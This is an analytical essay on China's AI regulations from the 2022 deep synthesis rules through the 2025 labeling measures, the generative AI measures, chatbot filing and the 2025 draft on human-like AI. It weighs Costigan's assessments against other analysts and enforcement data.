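Regulators do enforce consent in other settings. In September 2026, the CAC reported that a real estate company in Chongqing was fined for storing more than 5,000 pieces of customers' facial data without separate consent, according to *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on Chinese data law. But that case concerned cameras on the company's premises, and the authorities relied on data protection law.

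### Where Costigan's reading needs correcting

Costigan quotes Article 4 as telling companies to "adhere to the current political direction", but the word is "correct", which she uses in her own summary. The misquotation slightly weakens her case, because "current" implies only that the Party has a policy, not that it has the right answer.

Article 17 requires visible labels on the output of services such as chatbots and face generators only where it may confuse or mislead the public. Costigan presents the labels as a general requirement, though Fortune included the condition in its January 2023 report on the rules. Providers of other services must offer a labeling function and prompt users to apply it. The hidden mark required by Article 16 has no such condition, so that duty is broader.

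Costigan quotes Article 7's requirements for user registration and for reviews of algorithms and ethics, and concludes that the article makes companies responsible for "user safety". She leaves out the next item on the list, the review of information before publication, which makes companies responsible for censorship as well. Including it would have helped her argument about Party control.

The most surprising gap is Article 9. Someone who wants to publish a satirical deepfake of an official must first give the company a verified identity, and Article 10 requires the company to inspect the result and report anything illegal or harmful. These duties probably restrict political speech more than the slogans about socialist values in Article 1 do. A country that copied the Provisions but left out Article 1 would still end anonymous use of these tools for publishing if it kept Article 9.

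### "Negative" content, rumors and the nation's image

Costigan's main objections are more convincing. She argues that only officials can decide what counts as "negative" content, since the word calls for a value judgment. The CAC's 2019 content rules had already made negative content an official category, so companies had some guidance, but officials wrote that category too.

Costigan notes that the China Internet Joint Rumor Refutation Platform, set up in 2018, predates the Provisions. It belongs to the CAC's center for reporting illegal and harmful information, and the website of the state news agency Xinhua runs it. Under Article 11 of the Provisions, AI companies must also refute false information when they find that someone has used their service to spread it. They must keep records and report to the CAC as well.

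The police have applied the wider ban on rumors to different kinds of false claims. In August 2026 the police ministry published 14 cases involving false claims about businesses, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). A man in Henan province had used AI to fake a car crash and posted the video on Douyin. Another man, in Jiangsu province, had not used AI, as far as the report shows. He had falsely claimed that a company's official video of a drifting car was AI-generated, and that a self-driving vehicle had hit a street cleaner. Most of the people involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. Many democracies would let a company sue over a fabricated crash, but few would send the police after someone for wrongly calling its video fake.

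The rules mention the nation's image in Articles 6 and 15, but Costigan quotes only Article 6. Article 15 requires a security assessment for tools that can generate objects or scenes involving the "national image", so the concern affects a product's design before anyone has misused it. In June 2026, the CAC announced penalties for accounts that had spread AI-made military falsehoods, saying they had misled the public and damaged the military's image (Jiang, 2026, *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*). A democracy might also recognize deceiving the public as a harm, but it is much more doubtful that a regulator should protect an army's reputation.

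Costigan also predicted that vague duties would let officials enforce the rules selectively. *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*, a February 2026 report in the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, provides some evidence for this. Its writer found that political dissent hardly ever appeared, while AI clips mocking foreign rivals circulated without much trouble, including fake footage of American soldiers arresting Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. This evidence comes from one person's browsing and can't show what officials intended.

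### State-linked operations

Lee argues that the Provisions "do not appear to apply" to operations by entities linked to the Chinese state. Article 3 gives part of the supervision to the police ministry, which researchers and American prosecutors have tied to Spamouflage, a network of fake accounts that harasses critics of Beijing on foreign platforms. Lee adds that propaganda made with deepfakes could count as following the "correct" political direction under Article 4.

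The Provisions contain no such exemption. Article 6 forbids any "organization or individual" to use deep synthesis for prohibited purposes. Lee's point is stronger as a claim about enforcement, since the police would have to investigate themselves. Article 2 also limits the Provisions to services within mainland China, so they may not cover a fake video posted on X or Facebook for viewers in Taiwan.

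Lee describes altered footage from Taiwan's presidential campaign in which a synthetic voice made the candidate Lai Ching-te appear to support a coalition of his opponents. Lee treats Beijing's role in that election as suspected, not proven, and mostly discusses what China could do next. ChinaTalk found only a few documented cases of state actors using deepfake presenters. Costigan accuses Beijing of hypocrisy over fake accounts but doesn't make the same charge about deepfakes, though it would apply equally well.

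### The 2025 Labeling Measures

The Provisions required labels but did not specify what they should look like. The Labeling Measures, in force since September 1, 2025, and a mandatory national standard supply those details. They implement the labeling duties in the earlier rules rather than replacing them, according to Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025).

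Visible labels have set formats. According to ChinaTalk, the text on an image must measure at least 5 percent of the image's shortest side, and an audio file needs either a spoken notice or a Morse-code-style tone for "AI". Hidden labels are metadata (information stored inside the file) that identify the provider and the item of content.

Social media platforms must look for three kinds of material:

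- files whose metadata confirms that AI made them
- posts whose users declare that they used AI
- posts without metadata or a declaration in which the platform detects signs of AI

Users must declare AI-generated content whenever they publish it. They may ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but the metadata must stay. The provider must first set out the user's responsibilities in an agreement and then keep a log for at least six months.

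*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, follows these rules through their first ten months. It finds that companies make money from the exception. Dreamina, ByteDance's image and video generator, watermarks free users' work but not paying subscribers'. ByteDance's overseas service Seedance 2.0 omits watermarks by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

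A screenshot or a change of file format can remove the metadata, and sellers on Taobao offer to strip visible watermarks. Platforms then have to rely on detection software, which is unreliable, especially for real footage that AI has edited. Qian cites commercial detectors that scored 91 percent on fully AI-made images but only 55 percent when AI had altered part of a genuine one.

Detection errors also hurt people who have not used AI. Digital artists have had so much of their work flagged as AI-generated that some livestream themselves drawing to prove they made it. Costigan's 2023 paper presents labels as a benefit to viewers and doesn't discuss this harm to human creators.

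ChinaTalk attributes the weak enforcement partly to competition, since no platform wants to be stricter than its rivals. The government itself promotes AI video as a source of growth. Clips from the American generators Sora and Veo are also popular on Chinese social media, but they lack the metadata that Chinese platforms look for.

### The 2026 campaign against AI misuse

The CAC has responded with more campaigns. In February 2026 it announced action against accounts that had posted AI content without labels, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). On April 28 it said that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI content properly: the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang, and Jimeng AI (the Chinese name of Dreamina). Officials summoned, warned and penalized those responsible but gave no details, Reuters reported.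 The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labeling rules, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026).

Two days later it announced a four-month national campaign. Its targets included disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of classic works, and "digital swill" (low-grade AI content), according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The first phase dealt with unregistered models, weak safety filters, poisoned training data and missing labels, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The second focused on harmful content and impersonation, and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports its results.

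| Action | Announced | Items removed | Accounts penalized | Sites, apps and other AI products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled content | Feb 2026 | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | Not reported |
| Campaign, first phase | Jul 6, 2026 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Over 14,000 |
| Campaign, second phase | Sep 2, 2026 | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Over 2,400 |

The number of products is well above the about 3,500 that the CAC dealt with between April and June of the previous year, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The increase could be due to stricter enforcement, or to there being more products to find.

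None of these figures show whether labeling works. The national campaign's totals combine missing labels with vulgar content, impersonation and false news, and the CAC doesn't say how much unlabeled material remained. OCPL compares the 960,000 items removed in an earlier two-month campaign with the more than 130 million videos uploaded to the Chinese internet every day. Most of those videos may be lawful, so the comparison is a poor measure of the share of violations that officials catch. Qian provides more direct evidence, having still found many obviously AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Xiaohongshu in early June 2026, while the national campaign was under way.

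Penalties can nonetheless be severe for a small company. In September 2026 the CAC reported that officials had taken a Sichuan company's chatbot and image generator offline, citing both the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Labeling Measures. HexCode reports that the service, which ran inside WeChat, had neither visible labels nor the required metadata. ByteDance's much larger products had received warnings and orders to correct the problem. The difference could support Costigan's worry about selective enforcement, but the Sichuan company may have been treated more harshly because it had also skipped its security assessment.

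### Costigan on AI slop

Costigan's view of Chinese enforcement has become more complicated since 2023. In *The trashified internet meets AI-generated content*, an April 2024 issue of her newsletter, she wrote that effective labeling could benefit users, regulators and companies everywhere. She repeated her warning about "rumors" but also suggested that China's censorship apparatus might be "oddly well-suited" to stopping the spread of AI junk, which would be "one good use" of a system she otherwise condemns.

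This is in tension with her 2023 argument. If labels and cleanups work in China because companies verify every user and inspect every upload, a democracy that borrows only the labels can't expect the same result. Since September 2025, many AI videos in China have also carried no label, despite the inspections and identity checks. On that evidence, a democracy would do better to borrow the consent and complaint clauses than the labels, because a person can use those clauses without software that reliably recognizes AI.

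Costigan returned to the subject in February 2026 in *Will Beijing Win its War Against AI Slop?* "Slop" is a popular term for mass-produced, low-quality AI content. Her introduction describes officials' long effort to control such material, which she considers "by nature in tension with a controlled cyberspace".

That tension applies to content the state has not approved, but Beijing also makes and promotes its own AI content. State television has broadcast an AI-animated series based on classical poems, and Chinese broadcasters use AI news anchors. Qian doubts that regulators are aiming for complete success. She thinks they may tolerate some unlabeled material and use periodic campaigns to limit it. The rules set no measurable standard for how much AI content a platform must detect, so officials can decide when a platform has missed too much.

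## How the earlier rules carried over into generative AI regulation

Costigan treats both early regulations as protection against generative AI. In her Asia Society paper, she writes that regulators had taken "concrete, if highly imperfect, steps" against its harmful applications, which she says include large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. She also expects China to "continue to set precedents, standards, and frameworks for AI governance", some of which she considers necessary protections and others unacceptable in a democracy.

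The first claim is legally sound. Companies file most generative models, including Baidu's chatbot Ernie, under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, as the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise explains in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. But the CAC considered those rules inadequate. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) explains that labels suit a fake video better than a chatbot's text, and that the Provisions covered only services provided over the internet, not generative systems running offline. On April 11, 2023, three months after the Provisions took effect, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI. Costigan's paper, from the same month, does not discuss them.

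China's early rules did become a precedent for its own later ones, as the legal text shows, but Costigan's prediction about precedents was more concerned with the rest of the world. She warned that the Party "might play a leading global role in determining AI's ethical standards". Sheehan doubts that Beijing was seeking that role. He calls global leadership in regulation a "nice-to-have" for China and notes that recommendation algorithms, its first target, were hardly a major subject of international debate. Chinese policy advisers had even hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act, but it was moving too slowly. Sheehan does expect Chinese products to carry the rules abroad, for example as content controls on language models in Indonesia.

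### Clauses the CAC reused

| Duty | Recommendation Provisions | Deep Synthesis Provisions | Interim Measures | Does the new clause name an earlier rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | Art. 1 | Art. 1 | Art. 4 | No |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Art. 9 | Arts. 16, 17 | Art. 12 | Yes, the Deep Synthesis Provisions |
| Filing with the algorithm registry | Art. 24 | Art. 19 | Art. 17 | Yes, the Recommendation Provisions |
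| Security assessment | Art. 27 | Arts. 15, 20 | Art. 17 | No, it refers to "relevant state provisions" |
| Protection of minors | Art. 18 | No separate clause | Art. 10 | No |
| Complaints | Art. 22 | Art. 12 | Art. 15 | No |

The clearest evidence of continuity is that the generative AI rules refer to both earlier regulations. Article 12 requires providers to label generated images and video in accordance with the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Article 17 applies the filing procedure from the Recommendation Provisions and keeps the registry's old test for who must file.

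The Interim Measures add to the earlier rules without replacing them. For instance, the Deep Synthesis Provisions still require a chatbot company that lets users clone voices to display the prompt about consent that Costigan welcomed, although the Interim Measures do not repeat that requirement.

The clause on minors is narrower in the Interim Measures than in the Recommendation Provisions. Article 10 of the Interim Measures only requires companies to take effective measures against minors' overreliance on or addiction to generative AI. It omits the list of harmful content and the children's version included in Article 18 of the Recommendation Provisions.

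The main addition concerns training data. The Deep Synthesis Provisions already required companies to keep this data secure and follow data protection law, but they set no standard for its quality. Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires lawful sources, respect for intellectual property, consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and efforts to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Article 9 is also stricter than the earlier rules because it holds providers legally responsible, as content producers, for what their chatbots write.

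Article 7 does not settle whether training a model on copyrighted books infringes copyright. A contributor to ChinaFile's June 2026 forum compares the answers Chinese legal scholars have proposed in draft AI laws. A draft from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would let developers use published works without permission if they paid for them and let authors opt out. Costigan also wrote an essay on generative AI and copyright in China, which she republished in her newsletter in December 2025.

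### What the CAC softened

The April 2023 draft was much harder to comply with than the final text. It required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which Sheehan called "a potentially impossible standard" for models trained on text from millions of websites. It also required generated content to be "true and accurate", although language models often invent facts. Under the final text, providers must take effective measures to improve the accuracy of both.

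The draft's scope was not limited to services for the public, but the final text exempts research and development, as well as business and industrial uses that do not directly serve the public, according to *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025). The draft gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced unlawful content, and the final text dropped that deadline but still requires a correction. The CAC also removed the draft's fines, which had matched those in the Recommendation Provisions.

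Zou and Zhang attribute the narrower scope and lighter duties to comments during the public consultation. They also note that the final text gives "development" more weight than the draft did and cites the Law on the Promotion of Scientific and Technological Progress, a statute meant to encourage innovation, as part of its legal basis. Some prominent Chinese scholars had argued that the greatest danger to the country was falling behind in AI.

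The CAC gave way on demands that no company could meet or that would have slowed the industry, but it kept the clauses on political content, which require core socialist values and ban content that threatens state power. This fits Costigan's view that control comes first for Beijing. It fits less well with her emphasis on Xi's personal outlook, because companies and scholars won real concessions within three months.

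### How filing works for chatbots

The CAC added a second, much more demanding procedure for generative AI before launch, although the written rules appear to require only the simple post-launch registration used for recommendation algorithms. Bit Wise reconstructed the procedure from official documents, Chinese legal analysis and interviews with lawyers between April and June 2024.

A company with a new chatbot usually starts with the ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. If the chatbot is for the public, officials then ask for what lawyers call the large-model filing. For this the company submits:

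- a report on its own security assessment
- the service agreement for users
- its rules for annotating training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

The company also opens test accounts for the provincial branch of the CAC so that officials can question the chatbot before the public does. If they dislike its answers, the company adjusts the model and submits it again, sometimes more than once. A February 2024 technical standard, the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, covers the training data, the model and the assessment. After launch, the company stays in contact with the CAC, much as social media platforms do.

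No official document explains what the testers look for. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected political and other content controls to be the main concern. Sources disagreed on other points, including whether provincial offices run the tests themselves or pass the papers on to Beijing. One lawyer said of the general pattern, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

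By August 2024, 190 models had completed the registration process. In May, the Chinese technology news site 36Kr had counted 305 models in China, about 45 percent of them registered. The unregistered share can't be treated as a failure rate, because research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them, and the CAC publishes only successful filings. Companies cannot formally fail the process, but they can spend a long time revising their models.

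Analysts disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Zhang, who says lawyers observed that many companies only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan describes officials withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots, since the CAC can keep a product offline until the agency is satisfied with its answers. In her 2024 article, Zhang also calls the pre-launch assessment "a licensing requirement", so the disagreement may be mostly about how strictly officials applied it.

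Apps operating outside the system already faced consequences in the summer of 2023. Zhang reports that Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese app store shortly before the Interim Measures took effect.

This history shows a weakness in Costigan's reliance on the wording of the rules. A reader who compared only the texts would conclude that chatbots face the same filing duty as news feeds, and would miss that chatbots are also tested before launch.

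### Sheehan, Zhang and Carr on how the rules fit together

Sheehan's account of the Chinese approach best explains this reuse. He calls the regulations "vertical", because each covers one group of applications, and "iterative", because the CAC issues a new rule when the last one proves too narrow. Officials built the registry once, learned from it, and could then add it to later rules with a single clause. The registry also creates work for companies. Sheehan found that some had to make more than five separate filings for one app, each for a different algorithm.

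He thinks other governments can learn from this structure even if they reject the content, since a disclosure system can serve censorship in one country and democratic oversight in another. His argument is close to Costigan's but easier to defend, because he asks readers to study how a regulator builds up its skills, while she asks them to admire certain clauses that may or may not work. He also criticizes American politicians who promote their own plans by invoking the fear that China will write "the rules of the road." Costigan's warning that Washington is ceding leadership to Beijing relies on a milder form of the same fear.

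In 2023, Sheehan also expected the separate rules to lead to a comprehensive AI law, which the State Council had said it would start working on that year. Three years later, the ChinaFile contributor who compared the scholars' drafts still considered it uncertain whether any would become official regulation. China has so far kept adding narrow rules instead of passing a comprehensive law.

Angela Zhang poses a more serious challenge to Costigan, arguing that the Interim Measures and China's local AI laws "offer little protective value to the Chinese public" and mainly signal support for the industry. She draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who showed that a law can change behavior by conveying information and coordinating people, even without punishing anyone. On this reading, investors and companies could infer from the softened final text that the crackdown on technology firms would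 not extend to AI, and ministries and local governments could infer that they should help. The state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and is a major customer, so it has little reason to be strict with them.

Zhang is persuasive about the protections that Costigan values. For example, an analysis that the Carnegie Endowment published in February 2026 calls the Interim Measures' clause on minors a vague appeal with no details and no enforcement afterward. But "lenient" poorly describes a system in which officials question a chatbot before its release and send it back for retraining. The rules are strict about what a chatbot may say and much looser about most other harms, so Zhang and Sheehan may both be right about different clauses. Zhang's argument also concerns the later rules, and does not show that the consent and complaint clauses of 2022 and 2023 are worthless.

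Courts have supplied some protection that the Interim Measures lack. In September 2025, Costigan wrote in *The Long Game* that courts in Hangzhou, a center of China's AI industry, were trying to restrain generative AI while encouraging its local development. Another ChinaFile contributor describes a Hangzhou case about a man who supervised quality control for a language model. His employer said that AI could now do much of his work, offered him a lower-paid job and dismissed him when he refused it. The court ruled the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation, though none of the CAC's generative AI rules would have helped him.

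More than three years after Costigan, the cybersecurity scholar Madeline Carr (2026) makes a similar argument in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*. Carr responds to Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, who wants governments to slow the development of powerful models. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside AI companies and ends with global agreements that include China. Carr sees "a China-shaped hole in this narrative" because China already has rules, assessments, filings and technical standards. China developed these in stages alongside the technology, beginning with the 2022 rules.

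Carr is right about the stages, and the cross-references in the Interim Measures support her account. But Amodei worries about how powerful the models are becoming, while the CAC's tests concentrate on what chatbots say to the public. A Chinese laboratory that trains a dangerous model and keeps it for research falls outside the Interim Measures. Bit Wise suggests that officials could one day use their access to models before release to check for severe risks, but this doesn't prove that China already regulates such risks.

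### Human-like AI services

On December 27, 2025, the CAC published a draft regulation for AI that imitates people, and Costigan wrote about it the same day. She titled her piece *Use Generative AI; Don't Let It (Ab)use You* and introduced the draft as an attempt to tackle "addiction" to "human-like" products. The draft covered services that mimic human personality, ways of thinking and communication styles. Like the Interim Measures, it applied to services for the public in mainland China and left out companies' internal tools, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

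Much of China's draft regulation of human-like AI came from the earlier rules. Mok (2026) notes in *Tentative Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic Interaction Services Using Artificial Intelligence* that providers again had to follow core socialist values and that some might need a security assessment. The duty to tell users that they are talking to AI extends labeling from finished videos to conversations. Bloomberg Law's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025) reports that providers had to give this notice when a user logged in, again every two hours, and whenever the user showed signs of depending on the service too much. The CAC accepted comments on the draft until January 25, 2026.

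Carnegie Endowment's analysis describes the draft regulation as the first time China has applied its methods against internet and video game addiction to AI systems. These include time limits on games and a "minor mode" that parents can switch on. The draft is the first to do this for chatbots, but Article 8 of the Recommendation Provisions had already banned recommendation models that lead users into addiction. The earlier rules dealt with an endless supply of videos, while the draft dealt with a new source of dependence, attachment to the AI itself.

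Costigan could count this as support for her 2023 argument. A notice every two hours is easy to check and requires no political judgment, so a democracy could copy it without the clause on socialist values. Detecting overdependence is harder to separate from surveillance, because a company must monitor how a person talks to the chatbot to know when to intervene. People tell these chatbots things they would not post in public, so the monitoring is more intrusive than in a video app.

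### Costigan on the "but China" argument and AGI

Under China's filing system, Chinese companies had to pass government tests before launching a public chatbot, at a time when no American company faced such a requirement. The system contradicts the premise of the "but China" argument, which holds that American companies cannot accept rules because their Chinese competitors have none. In early December 2025, Costigan asked whether "but China" would "remain a strong enough argument against regulation" as the risks of AI became clearer.

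Angela Zhang's work offers a better version of the companies' argument. She thinks China's leniency may give its AI firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The exemption for research supports her view, since it means the rules do little to slow the training of new models. But she also warns that weak rules could lead to accidents and even disasters, and she calls for more cooperation with China on safety, not for deregulation in other countries.

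The competition argument also depends on both countries racing toward the same goal. In the introduction to a March 2026 issue of her newsletter, titled *AGI Later, AI Prudence Now*, Costigan asserted that Beijing is "not on board with the race to AGI, however defined". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. She had similarly argued in November 2025 that China was ahead of the Trump administration in putting AI to practical use, and contrasted America's "one busy CEO" with China's five-year plan.

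Others had already taken the same side. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading" and argues that Chinese strategy favors long-term development goals. The Jamestown Foundation's China Brief (2025) takes the opposing side. It traces an interest in general-purpose intelligence through Party and government documents since the 2017 national AI plan, and argues that Beijing sees AGI as a way to modernize the country and gain international power.

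The regulations cannot settle this dispute, because rules that govern public services and exempt research would suit both a government that cares mainly about applications and one that wants its laboratories to pursue AGI undisturbed. Costigan's claim is also about the government in Beijing, and Chinese companies may have other plans. One ChinaFile contributor writes that all the Chinese labs began pursuing coding ability after Anthropic identified it as the key to self-improving AI.
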